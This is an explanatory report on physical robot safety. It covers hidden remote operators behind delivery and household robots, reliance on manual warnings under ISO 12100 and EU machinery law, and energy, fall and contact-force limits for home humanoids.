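A delivery robot that seems alone on the sidewalk may have a person watching through its cameras, sometimes from another country. Both companies in Chicago's pilot, Coco and Serve, use remote staff. These workers can get a robot past problems its software can't handle, which extends the range of conditions it can operate in. Their help also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what the robot could do on its own.

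### Who decides and who steers

Companies call these people operators, supervisors or pilots, but the titles don't reveal how much of the work they do. There are three basic arrangements:

| | Who decides what to do | Who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Software | Software |
| Remote assistance | A person, at difficult points | Software |
| Teleoperation | A person | A person |

According to Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025, remote supervisors monitor the company's fleet by live video and can help a robot at an intersection or when it can't navigate. If a robot is damaged or doesn't have enough battery to get home, a nearby team member goes out to it. A robot can also override a supervisor who puts it at risk of a collision, which implies that supervisors sometimes direct its movements.

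The arrangements differ most when the connection fails. A robot that someone is only monitoring can carry on, one that relies on remote assistance can continue until it next needs a decision, and a teleoperated robot has to stop at once.

### One handover

Suppose a robot comes to a sidewalk closed by roadworks. Its software finds no route, so the robot stops and sends a request for help, which waits in a queue if every operator is busy. An operator checks the robot's video to see what is in front of it and decides whether it should wait, turn back or go around the barriers. The operator may mark a path for the robot to follow or drive it directly. Once the robot is past the barriers, the operator returns control to the software, which plans the rest of the trip.

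Remote staff can help only if the software detects that something is wrong, so they probably had no chance to help the Serve robot that failed to detect a bus shelter in Chicago. They can also make mistakes, as Coco's operator did at another shelter.

### Kiwibot's workers in Colombia

Kiwibot, then called Kiwi Campus, presented its robots at Berkeley as autonomous. The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery* summarizes a San Francisco Chronicle report that workers in Colombia were operating them for $2 an hour. The workers used GPS and cameras to send each robot instructions every 5 to 10 seconds. The company's website had videos of computer vision identifying obstacles but didn't show the workers.

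The robots had a top speed of 1.5 mph (0.67 m/s) and carried food an average of only 200 m, because couriers brought it to them from restaurants in town. A trip of that length takes about five minutes, so it would have needed 30 to 60 instructions. If each worker guided one robot at a time, the guidance cost about 17 cents per trip. At $20 an hour, the same guidance would have cost about $1.66, more than half the $2.80 delivery price given in The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It* (2019). According to The Hustle, paying the workers was cheaper than building an advanced lidar system.

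Kiwi called its method "parallel autonomy" and insisted that the robots were more than remote-control cars. This is partly fair, because a robot that receives an instruction every 5 to 10 seconds has to steer itself for the 3 to 7 m in between. But a person chose the path, and choosing the path is a large part of what most people mean by "autonomous".

The company had not kept its operators secret. In September 2018, Finance Colombia reported that operators in Bogotá monitored the robots in real time and dealt with any problems. That sounds like much less work than sending an instruction every few seconds. According to The New York Times, employees in Medellín at first guided the robots entirely by remote control, and by November 2019 they were setting and adjusting waypoints. Some of the disagreement may come from people describing the system at different stages.

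People did much of the physical work too. A courier, Turhan Ammons, told The New York Times that he carried nearly half his orders the whole way on foot or by Segway. Kiwi had reported more than 60,000 robotic deliveries in two years, and it is unclear whether that total included orders like these.

Many critics objected mainly to the pay. The Bold Italic reports that the workers earned less than $2 an hour, which was above Colombia's minimum wage, and that Berkeley's student government passed a bill condemning the company. Higher pay would have answered that objection, but customers would still have misunderstood what the robot could do. Sodexo's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a college in Georgia that used Kiwibots, states more openly that supervisors monitor the robots and take control if a warning or critical event occurs.

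### What Coco, Starship and Serve count

Coco was open about its operators from the start. Vice's *A ‘Robot’ Delivery Startup With Human Operators Is Pushing No Tips* quotes the company's early website, which promised a remote human operator "always on duty" and invited job applicants to "drive our robots". Buntz (2025), in *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*, describes a fleet of more than 1,000 robots in which onboard software handles basic navigation and human pilots take over at places such as busy intersections and construction zones. Coco has thus moved from teleoperation toward remote assistance and wants each operator to manage several robots.

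Starship and Serve put more emphasis on autonomy. Serve describes its robots as Level 4, meaning that they can drive without human oversight "for periods of time" in their intended operating environments. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a summary for investors, gives figures for all three companies, and Serve Robotics (2026) adds a completion rate:

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
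|---|---|---|
| Starship | More than 99% autonomous | Operating time |
| Serve | Less than 5% teleoperated (a goal) | Distance |
| Serve | 99.8% completed | Deliveries |
| Coco | Less than 300 milliseconds | Time to transfer control to a person |

These figures aren't comparable across companies because each measures something different. They also don't show where people help, which matters more than the percentage. Five percent of a one-mile trip is 80 m, enough to cross five streets 15 m wide. Serve could have people drive its robots across every street on such a trip and still meet its goal. For Starship, 1% of a 30-minute trip is 18 seconds. A robot moving at 4 mph covers 32 m in that time, or about two crossings.

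Serve's staffing gives some independent support for its claim that one supervisor can oversee several deliveries. In the last quarter of 2025, an average of 547 robots were making deliveries each day, and they were available for a combined 6,676 hours a day. Watching each robot individually would have taken about 835 eight-hour shifts a day. At the end of the year, the company had about 186 operations employees, some of whom did other jobs. Unless contractors did most of the supervising, each supervisor must have covered several robots.

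Serve also argues in its *Form 10-K* for 2024 that remote staff are inadequate as a robot's main protection, because people make mistakes and data networks "frequently fail, slow down or get interrupted". Its robots therefore brake automatically to avoid a collision, and a mechanical brake stops them if the power or computer fails. Serve has an interest in making this argument because it competes with companies that rely more on remote driving, but the point about networks also applies to its own supervisors.

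In the same document, Serve says that occasional human support is especially valuable for "high consequence safety-critical decisions". The two statements may be compatible, since a person can decide whether a crossing looks safe while the robot handles anything that needs a response within a fraction of a second. But the emergency brake depends on the robot's own sensors, so it may not work when an operator steers toward something those sensors can't detect, such as clean glass.

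### How far a robot travels during the delay

A remotely driven robot keeps moving until the operator's command takes effect, just as a warehouse robot does before it starts to brake. Coco's 300 milliseconds covers only the transfer of control. The operator also has to receive the video, understand it and react, so the table includes a longer delay of 1.5 seconds as an assumption:

| Speed | Distance in 0.3 s | Distance in 1.5 s |
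|---|---|---|
| 2 mph, a Kiwibot's later top speed | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 5 mph, about the speed of a Coco robot | 0.7 m | 3.4 m |
| 11 mph, the top speed of Serve's newest robots | 1.5 m | 7.4 m |

The robot then has to brake. If it slows by 2 m/s every second, it needs another 6 m to stop from 11 mph, for a total of more than 13 m. If someone stepped out 2 m ahead, an operator could probably stop a Kiwibot in time, but not a Serve robot at full speed, so faster robots have to rely more on automatic braking.

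When a robot stops before it asks for help, the wait is usually harmless on a wide sidewalk. But the robot may have stopped halfway across a street, or on a curb ramp like the one Emily Ackerman needed in Pittsburgh.

### When several robots need help at once

The wait depends on how busy the operator is. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait as

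W = sρ/(1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time the operator takes to handle a request, and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. Suppose each request takes one minute on average. With 30 requests an hour, the operator is busy half the time and the average wait is one minute. With 48 requests an hour the wait is four minutes, and with 54 it is nine, so an 80% increase in requests makes the wait nine times as long.

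Sacra describes labor as the main variable cost that companies can reduce, so they save money by giving each operator more robots. But robots' waits for help grow fastest when the operator has little spare time.

Real requests also tend to come in groups. A storm or a broken traffic signal can stop many robots at once, as can a software error like the one that sent a cluster of Coco robots onto a sidewalk in Lincoln Park. If ten robots need help from one operator at the same time and each takes a minute, the last one waits nine minutes. A company can reduce the problem by sharing operators between places, which helps with a local storm but not with an error that affects the whole fleet. Sacra reports that Coco reassigns idle operators to other robots, and even to other countries.

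### What a success rate leaves out

Serve's 99.8% completion rate is impressive, but the results announcement doesn't give the number of deliveries that needed human help. If robots complete a share p of deliveries alone and people rescue a share h of the rest, the completion rate is

S = p + (1 − p)h

Fleets with the same completion rate can depend on remote operators to very different degrees. If a fleet completes 98% of its deliveries alone and operators rescue 90% of the rest, its completion rate is 99.8%. A fleet that completes only half alone reaches the same rate if operators rescue 99.6% of the rest. Customers have no reason to care about the difference, but a city or an investor does, because the second fleet would fail to complete half its deliveries without operators.

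Human help is a reasonable way to run a delivery service, and it lets robots work in places they couldn't manage alone. But where and when the robots can work then depends on the mobile network and the staff schedule as well as the sidewalk. Even if the robot, its software and the street haven't changed since the day before, the robot could fail at a familiar crossing because a crowd leaving a stadium has overloaded the network, or because the company has doubled the number of robots per operator.

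Expansion makes these conditions harder to check. Serve had 2,000 robots in 20 cities at the end of 2025. *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026) reports about 2,050 robots in 44 cities three months later. Serve may run only hospital robots in some of the new cities, since it bought Diligent Robotics, the maker of Moxi, in January 2026. In every city where its sidewalk robots work, the company has to know where the mobile signal is weak.

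A city could ask companies to report how often people intervened per mile, where, and how long robots waited for help. San Francisco already requires monthly data on the robots' positions and malfunctions, so adding requests for help to that data would be a small change.

### Remote operators in the home

NEO, a humanoid household robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X opened orders in October 2025. At that time, a remote operator still had to perform every task, according to DroneXL (2025), which cited a hands-on test by The Wall Street Journal. The Robot Report wrote that 1X promised NEO would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day after delivery, and that owners could schedule a 1X operator for chores it didn't know.

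Reports from 2026 suggest that operators are still essential. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that operators would control NEO at first and that the robot should reach US homes at the end of the year. In October, the Russian technology magazine Computerra (2026) described a robot that was already on sale but was controlled by an operator wearing a virtual reality headset.

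It is harder to find out how often operators take over. Notebookcheck reported in 2026 that 1X had not specified which of NEO's functions would work autonomously at launch. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* gives December as the planned delivery date, so there is unlikely to be a record from ordinary households yet. Without a list of autonomous functions or an intervention rate, a buyer can't tell whether NEO will unload the dishwasher by itself or only when an operator is available.

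The subscription price puts a rough limit on the amount of remote work. If an operator costs 1X $20 an hour, the full $499 monthly fee would pay for about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left to cover the cost of the robot. The company would have to find cheaper labor, accept a loss or make the robot do most of the work alone.

Serve's remote staff handle unexpected problems with its delivery robots, whereas 1X's scheduled operators do chores that the owner has planned. If NEO drops a glass in front of a toddler when no operator is booked, it may have no human backup. Continuous monitoring could provide that backup, but it would require letting a company watch the home all day.

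Even occasional access is intrusive. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers must agree to let employees see inside their homes through the robot's cameras and control it remotely. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, defends this by saying, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product". The argument is plausible, because homes differ and a robot can't learn about all of them in a laboratory. The first customers, who pay $20,000, are therefore also helping to develop the product.

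1X offers no-go zones and can blur people's faces. But the robot's camera can still see into a no-go bedroom from the hall, and blurring faces doesn't hide a bank statement on the table. The owner can agree to being watched, but a visiting friend or a cleaner may not know that a remote operator could be watching.

Promotional videos make it harder still for buyers to judge what humanoids can do alone. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, cites a Wired report that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of NEO's movements in a demonstration of its new hands. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked how robot makers labeled ten of their videos. Three, all from the company Figure, were labeled autonomous, one was partly labeled, five had no label, and the 1X video couldn't be checked because it had no captions. None of the videos had a label showing when a person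 was in control, though a missing label doesn't prove that someone was.

One commentary in The Robot Report suggests that 1X should embrace teleoperation and sell NEO as a way for remote operators to do housework. The company would have to be open about when someone is in control and protect customers' privacy. Buyers would have a more accurate idea of what they were paying for, and owners who knew when an operator would connect could put away their bank statements first. Teleoperation would also make the service depend on the home's internet connection. If the connection failed while NEO was carrying a pan of hot water, the robot would have to put the pan down safely by itself.

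## Instruction manuals and foreseeable misuse

When neither the robot nor its surroundings enforce a limit, the maker usually puts a warning in the manual and relies on the owner to follow it. Safety engineers treat this as a last resort. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, explains what they should try first.

### Design first, warn last

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the current edition, divides a designer's safety measures into inherently safe design, safeguarding and information for use. Inherently safe design removes a hazard or reduces its risk by changing the machine itself. If that isn't enough, the designer adds safeguards such as guards or sensors. Information for use, which includes manuals, signs and signals, addresses any remaining risk.

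A robotic mower's low speed limits how hard it can hit someone, its housing and lift sensor help keep feet away from the turning blades, and a sign tells people to keep their distance.

An earlier edition, ISO (2003), explains this order by noting that a safe design is likely to stay effective, whereas safeguards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. The owners who taped over their vacuums' cliff sensors defeated a safeguard, but tape could not have changed the robots' low mass, which is part of their design.

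Even a careful owner sometimes forgets a safety instruction. If the owner follows it on 19 nights out of 20, a robot that runs every night will still run without that protection about 18 times a year.

ISO also counts measures that users take, including training, supervision and protective equipment. For example, MiR requires everyone near its warehouse robots to wear safety shoes. This rule can work because an employer can turn away workers who aren't wearing them.

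### What makes misuse foreseeable

ISO defines intended use as use that follows the instructions. On its own, this definition would let a maker reduce its responsibilities by adding restrictions to the manual. For example, if a vacuum maker wrote "do not use near pets", running the vacuum in a home with a dog would no longer count as intended use.

ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The designer has to consider it along with the intended use. Designers can predict that a child might sit on a mower, but probably not that a prankster would tape a knife to a robot vacuum. ISO is revising the standard that contains this definition and plans to publish the new edition in April 2027. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) includes a 2024 draft that keeps the definition and excludes misuse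 that is illegal or hard to predict.

The mower standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, as its warning signs and tests show. IEC specifies one sign for keeping a safe distance from a working mower and another against riding on it. Its foot probe test is based on a kneeling child who has ignored the first sign or is too young to read it. The warning is still required, but the design also has to offer some protection when people don't follow it.

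### Conditions that appear only as warnings

Robot vacuum makers rely more heavily on warnings. SwitchBot's *Safety Information* tells owners to check for cords, remove vases, and keep hair and fingers away from the suction port. It also tells them not to use the robot on broken glass, nails or burning cigarette butts. V-TAC's *Important Safety Instructions* for the VT-5556 prohibit picking up anything wet and require owners to supervise small children and pets while the device is running.

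temi makes a wheeled home robot with a tray. In temi's *Safety Warning*, it tells owners to clear small objects off the floor before the robot navigates by itself, never to leave pets alone with it, and to keep hot drinks off the tray.

The table compares some of these warnings with what a robot could detect, judging by the kinds of sensors already in use:

| Condition | Instruction to the owner | What a robot could detect |
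|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Keep the robot away (temi) | Most drops, with cliff sensors |
| Cords | Check for them first (SwitchBot) | Many of them, with a camera |
| Liquids | Don't pick up anything wet (V-TAC) | Some spills, but not what is in them |
| Pets | Don't leave them unattended (temi) | An animal, but not whether someone is minding it |
| Children | Supervise anyone under 13 (temi) | A small person, but not their exact age |
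| Hair | Keep it away from the suction port (SwitchBot) | A jammed brush, once the hair is caught |
| Someone asleep on the floor | Don't run the robot (Roborock) | Perhaps a body, but not loose hair |

Of the hazards that manuals warn about, stairs and cords are the easiest for a robot to handle itself, and makers have largely built in that ability, though tests and owners have found gaps. Adult supervision is much harder to check, because a camera near the floor would have trouble telling whether an adult on the sofa is watching the toddler or has dozed off.

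Age limits vary widely. Amazon warns against using Astro around children under 3 or small pets, because they could choke on small parts. A eufy manual, Manuals.online's *Important Safety Instructions*, allows children to use the device from the age of 8 if someone supervises or instructs them. temi sets its limit at 13, and Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, says its robot dogs are not suitable for anyone under 18. These limits cover different activities, so a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous robot. A robot couldn't reliably check whether someone meets these limits, but it could slow down or stop whenever anyone comes close.

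temi instead asks people to keep that distance themselves. Owners must make sure that everyone, including animals, stays at least 2 feet (60 cm) from the robot while it moves. In a hallway 1 m wide, that leaves 40 cm for the robot and the person together, so the person would have to step into another room to let it pass. The robot has a lidar sensor, so it could enforce much of this rule by stopping. A low animal might still be below the height that the lidar scans.

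### A scheduled night run with a dog in the house

Narwal tells owners not to run its robots in a room with an unattended pet. Yet scheduling is a standard feature of robot vacuums, and one that starts at 1:30 a.m., as Jesse Newton's did, may run while its owner is asleep and can't supervise a dog.

Whether the night run counts as misuse depends on the definition. ISO defines misuse by what the designer intended, and a designer who builds in a schedule must expect people to use it while they sleep, so the night run isn't misuse under this definition. The EU's Machinery Regulation instead defines it by the use intended in the instructions. If the manual requires supervision, the night run is misuse, but highly foreseeable misuse. A designer who follows either text would have to consider it.

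The maker could reasonably reply that, in a home with enough doors, the owner can follow both the schedule and the warning by shutting the dog in the bedroom before going to sleep. But the manual would be more useful if it included this advice instead of requiring supervision at 1:30 a.m.

Intertek's *When Robots Enter the Real World* treats pets and impulsive children as normal conditions in a home, which a robot must handle safely. Intertek sells safety testing, so it benefits when makers test for more conditions, but it would be hard to argue that a dog in a family home is abnormal.

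Clearing the floor at bedtime helps less than it seems to. Suppose the owner checks the floor at 11 p.m., and the dog is equally likely to have an accident at any time until 7 a.m. If the robot starts at 1:30 a.m., 2.5 of those 8 hours have passed, so about 31% of the night's accidents have already happened unseen. If it started at 11 p.m. and ran for an hour, at most 12.5% could happen before it finished.

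Starting the run straight after the check would therefore cut the risk by at least 60% without a new sensor. The app could encourage this by sending a reminder at bedtime and starting the run only after the owner confirms that the floor is clear. But the robot would make noise for an hour while people are trying to fall asleep, and some owners would confirm without looking.

ISO 12100 defines harm as injury or damage to health and excludes damage to domestic animals and property, so a designer who relied on it alone could overlook those risks. The standard covers the risk that a robot trips someone on the way to the bathroom, but not the risk that it ruins a rug or catches a dog's tail. Drafts of the new edition keep this exclusion, although ISO notes that the same risk assessment method would also work for animals and property.

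### Warnings for humanoids

Sellers of humanoid robots exclude much more of ordinary home life. Legit's *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions*, a reseller's safety sheet for Unitree humanoids, forbids using them near children, pregnant women, elderly people or people with reduced mobility. The user must keep the robot in sight and the area around it clear of people and animals. The sheet lists research, education, development, demonstration and entertainment as intended purposes, but not housework.

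These limits make sense in a laboratory, but the sheet is inconsistent. An instruction to be careful when operating the robot near children comes one line before a ban on using it near children at all.

The recommended distance of at least 1 m also looks too short. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree R1 User Manual*, from Unitree's German distributor, lists the R1 as 1.23 m tall and 25 to 29 kg, depending on the version. If the robot fell over without bending, its head would land about 1.23 m from its feet, so it could hit someone standing 1 m away.

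The R1 can't balance while it is getting up, so an operator has to hold it by a handle behind its shoulders until it switches to its walking mode. To stop the robot in an emergency, the operator must hold two controller buttons for more than 5 seconds, and the robot then gradually lowers itself to the ground. The long press presumably prevents accidental stops, but it is slow for an emergency compared with the limit for a mower, which must stop its blades within 2 seconds of being lifted.

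UBTECH, another Chinese humanoid maker, forbids using its robot in any scenario that the manual doesn't specify. This resembles an operational design domain (ODD), which also excludes anything the maker leaves out. But the user has to enforce the rule, and the more tasks a robot can do, the more tempting it is to try one that isn't listed.

1X sells NEO for the home. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) calls the robot "consumer-ready" and says it automates everyday chores. If 1X required owners to watch the robot and keep the area clear of people and animals, as Legit does, NEO would save them very little time. Customers can't check all the conditions before they pay a deposit, because under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* they see the terms of sale only when they buy the robot.

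### When a warning is enough in law

In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French occupational safety organization. The regulation legally requires manufacturers to first remove hazards or minimize risks through design, then add protective measures, and then inform users of any remaining risks. If abnormal use would create a risk, the manufacturer must design the machine to prevent that use.

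A warning is enough only for risks that design and safeguards can't deal with. Unitree's terms for its robot dogs require users to accept responsibility for "all consequences" of their actions. Where the regulation applies, such a clause wouldn't remove the manufacturer's duty to build a safe machine.

Manufacturers sometimes warn of a remaining risk and say that training or protective equipment could reduce it. If such risks keep causing similar serious or fatal accidents, and the type of machine is inherently dangerous enough, the regulation requires the European Commission to add it to a list of machines that need special assessment procedures.

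The regulation excludes household appliances, so these duties don't apply to an ordinary robot vacuum, which comes under other EU product rules. Although IEC includes robotic mowers in its household appliance series, the current directive covers them, so the new regulation should too.

A humanoid sold for housework is harder to classify. The exclusion may apply if it counts as a household appliance. If it instead counts as machinery and its behavior can evolve through learning, its control system must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The maker would then have to define that space, which the regulation doesn't require of robot vacuum makers.

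In July 2026 the EU decided to move its technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2, 2028 to add them, and the regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. A humanoid robot would need such a system to replace a warning about children with a safeguard.

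Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If so, a warning may not protect the maker from liability, although an owner who ignored it may recover less or nothing. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also looks at design. It announced the LawnBott recall partly because a foot could reach the mower's blades.

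### Can some limits only be stated?

Makers can fairly argue that some limits have to stay in the manual. A vacuum has to pick up hair, so its designer can't keep hair away from the brush. Extra sensors cost money and cause false alarms, as when a robot's drop sensor mistakes a black rug for a ledge. The Machinery Regulation makes some allowance for this. If a manufacturer can't fully meet a requirement with current technology, the machine must come as close to it as possible.

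The argument is weaker when the robot doesn't need to recognize the exact condition in the warning. A vacuum that can't distinguish spilled water from spilled bleach could still avoid both if it could detect wet floors. A brush motor that cut out as soon as hair pulled tight would have limited the injury in Changwon, even if the robot couldn't recognize a sleeping woman. But a cut-out that sensitive would also stop the robot on the fringe of a rug.

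The argument also fails when the maker already has the information it needs. A robot that starts on a schedule stores the start time, so its app can send a reminder beforehand. A robot with lidar can measure its distance from a person's legs, so it doesn't have to rely on the person to stay 2 feet away.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. The woman in Changwon was asleep, and a toddler or a visitor is unlikely to have read the manual. *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) says that safe use of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot depends on the customer following the documentation. Unless the documentation allows it, Spot is not intended for homes or for use near children or others "who may not appreciate the hazards". The argument for relying on the customer is strongest when a business leases Spot, because the business can train its staff and lock the door to the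 area where the robot works. A company that sells a robot for family homes can't exclude children without losing many of its customers.

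## Mass, speed and force, from vacuums to humanoids

A robot vacuum that fails to detect someone's ankle bumps into it. Even a good vacuum often hits things, as RTINGS's tests on carpet showed. People usually tolerate these collisions, largely because each one carries very little energy. A mistake by a humanoid doing housework could release thousands of times as much.

### Energy from vacuums to delivery robots

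Kinetic energy, ½mv², puts very different machines on one scale. The mower figure is the limit in CENELEC's standard, and the delivery robots are at the top speed and weight in each city's rules:

| Robot | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.18 J |
| Mower at the standard's limit | 12 kg | 0.9 m/s | 5 J |
| Humanoid, walking | 60 kg | 1 m/s | 30 J |
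| Delivery robot, Boston | 68 kg with cargo | 2.2 m/s (5 mph) | 170 J |
| Delivery robot, Washington | 41 kg without cargo | 4.5 m/s (10 mph) | 410 J |

The Washington robot weighs 40% less than the Boston one but has 2.4 times the kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of the speed. Even a robot at the 50 lb limit in Washington's pilot would have about 230 J at 10 mph. At the temporary limit of 250 lb, it would have about 1,130 J. A city worried about collisions could cap energy directly. Under a cap of 170 J, a 90 lb robot could travel at up to about 6.5 mph.

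Many delivery robots are slower than these rules allow, but some are fast. Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’* describes robots on Miami's sidewalks that reach 11 mph. At that speed, a robot has almost five times the kinetic energy it has at 5 mph.

Energy explains why a vacuum can find furniture by hitting it and a delivery robot can't detect obstacles that way, but it only partly explains which robots people accept. Chicago's petitioners complained mostly about blocked sidewalks, and pedestrians don't choose to meet a delivery robot the way owners choose to have a vacuum.

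### What happens when a humanoid falls

By this measure, a walking humanoid looks fairly harmless, with less than a fifth of the energy of the Boston robot. A fall changes that. If the robot's center of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, the fall releases up to

E = mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 J

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height. This is almost 18 times the robot's energy when walking. The true figure is a little lower, because the center of mass of a robot lying down is still perhaps 10 cm above the floor.

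When a humanoid robot topples over, its head hits the floor hardest. The tip of a stiff pole of length L, falling from upright, lands at a speed of √(3gL). If a robot 1.8 m tall fell the same way, its head would land at about 7.3 m/s, or 16 mph. A robot that bends its knees or puts out its arms would land more gently.

A wheeled robot usually stays upright when the power goes off and the brakes engage, because its center of mass stays between its wheels. A humanoid balances on two small feet by constantly adjusting its joints. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* calls this "actively controlled stability" and notes that such a robot could become unstable without power.

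Suppose the power fails and the ankles go limp while the rest of the body stays stiff. A small initial lean θ₀ then grows to roughly

θ = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

after t seconds. With h at 0.9 m, a lean of 1° becomes about 3° after half a second and 14° after one second. Brakes that lock the joints would help if the robot happened to be standing with its weight over its feet, but in mid-stride it could still topple like a statue on one leg.

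An emergency button that cuts the power could therefore drop the robot on the person who pressed it. A safer stop keeps the balance software running while the robot lowers itself to the ground, as Unitree's R1 does. This doesn't work if the fault is in the balance software, a leg motor or the battery. The remaining protection is to keep people out of reach of a fall, but a robot 1.8 m tall can land anywhere in a circle of about 10 m², the floor area of a small bedroom.

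### Injuries that need little energy

Some of the worst injuries have little to do with how fast a robot is moving. The vacuum in Changwon had a fraction of a joule of kinetic energy when it caught a sleeping woman's hair, and its brush motor then pulled the hair in. A mower's blades can cut a foot at any driving speed. A robot's gripper or a folding knee joint can crush a finger while hardly moving, because the motor keeps pushing.

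Batteries store far more energy than any of these movements involves. A 1 kWh battery holds 3.6 million joules, nearly 7,000 times the energy of the humanoid's fall. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw off a shower of sparks. In a home, a fall like that could start a fire even if nobody was close enough to be hit.

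The energy in a collision can also come from the person. In the Jersey City collision that injured a cyclist, the Avride delivery robot had at most about 62 J of kinetic energy, while an 80 kg cyclist riding at 12 mph has about 1,150 J. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports that a New Jersey cyclist, apparently the same one, plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company.

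Height matters too. A vacuum that falls from a loft can land with as much energy as some delivery robots have on the sidewalk. If its cliff sensors correctly stop it at the top of a dark staircase, it has no kinetic energy, but someone could still trip over it and fall down the stairs.

The same force can be harmless or painful depending on the contact area. A force of 50 N applied through a padded surface of 50 cm² produces a pressure of 1 N/cm². Applied through a sharp corner of 0.1 cm², it produces 500 N/cm², enough to hurt almost anyone.

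### Limits based on pain

ISO/TS 15066, the guide from which CENELEC takes force values for mowers, deals with this by limiting both force and pressure. It covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people, and it distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body against something, so the person can't move away. In transient contact, the body part can recoil, and the limits are generally twice as high. Some of the force limits are:

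| Body area | Trapped | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | Not permitted |
| Forehead | 130 N | Not permitted |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N |

The values for the lower leg match the mower standard's limits. Each body area also has a pressure limit, such as 120 N/cm² for a trapped breastbone, so a robot with a sharp corner can exceed the limit even if its force is low.

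The pressure limits come from tests in which 100 healthy adults indicated when pressure began to hurt, so the limits are well below the level that would injure a healthy adult. Home robots would also be around toddlers and frail 85-year-olds, who may not have the same margin of safety.

The guide also provides a simple model for working out how fast a robot may be moving when it touches someone. It treats the chest as a 40 kg mass behind a spring with a stiffness k of 25 N/mm. The highest permitted speed is

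v = F/√(μk), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

Here F is the force limit, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the person's chest and the robot. For a 60 kg humanoid that walks stiffly into someone's chest, μ is 24 kg and the speed limit is 0.36 m/s, about a third of walking speed. At 1 m/s, the peak force would be about 775 N, nearly three times the force limit.

ISO has since moved these rules into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that the revision took nearly eight years and includes the requirements for collaborative robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers complete installations, which it calls robot cells. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that a cell can rely on scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead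 of a fence.

A maker of home humanoids can use the contact limits in ISO 10218, but that standard is written for industry. According to ISO's proposal for a standard on balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. Its contact limits are also based on a robot touching someone in a controlled way, which a falling robot doesn't do.

### Lighter bodies, soft covers and yielding motors

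Makers of home humanoids have made their robots lighter. The R1 weighs 25 to 29 kg and is 1.23 m tall. If its center of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about 150 to 175 J, less than a third of the energy for the 60 kg robot. 1X lists NEO at 66 lb (30 kg). NEO is taller, at about 1.68 m, so its fall would release roughly 250 J, still 50 times the mower limit.

Lower mass helps less when the robot walks into someone. The contact model gives these limits for the chest, with a soft cover that has a stiffness of 10 N/mm:

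| Robot | Highest permitted speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 60 kg, hard surface | 0.36 m/s |
| 30 kg, hard surface | 0.43 m/s |
| 60 kg, soft cover | 0.68 m/s |
| 30 kg, soft cover | 0.80 m/s |

Halving the mass raises the permitted speed by only about 20%, while adding the cover nearly doubles it. The cover has to be thick because it compresses by 28 mm at the force limit and gives no further protection once it is flat. Even the light, padded robot has to slow down from 1 m/s before it touches anyone.

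1X's NEO has a soft body made of a polymer lattice. In October 2025, Figure announced that its Figure 03 has 9% less mass than the Figure 02, soft textiles on the outside, and foam where the robot could pinch someone. In the contact model, the lower mass raises the permitted speed by about 2%, so the foam is probably the more useful change.

A lower gear ratio also makes an arm give way more easily when it hits someone. A gearbox multiplies a motor's torque by the gear ratio N, but it multiplies the rotor's resistance to being turned from outside by N². With a ratio of 100, a rotor with a moment of inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² feels like 4 kg at the end of a 0.5 m arm. With a ratio of 10, it feels like 40 g. 1X avoids high gear ratios by using high-torque motors that pull on tendons.

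An arm that yields easily isn't necessarily weak. 1X says NEO can lift 154 lb (70 kg), which takes almost 690 N. That is nearly five times the force limit for a trapped chest, so software has to keep the force low around people. A weak robot would be safer, but it couldn't lift a heavy laundry basket or catch itself when it stumbled.

### A robot that kneels

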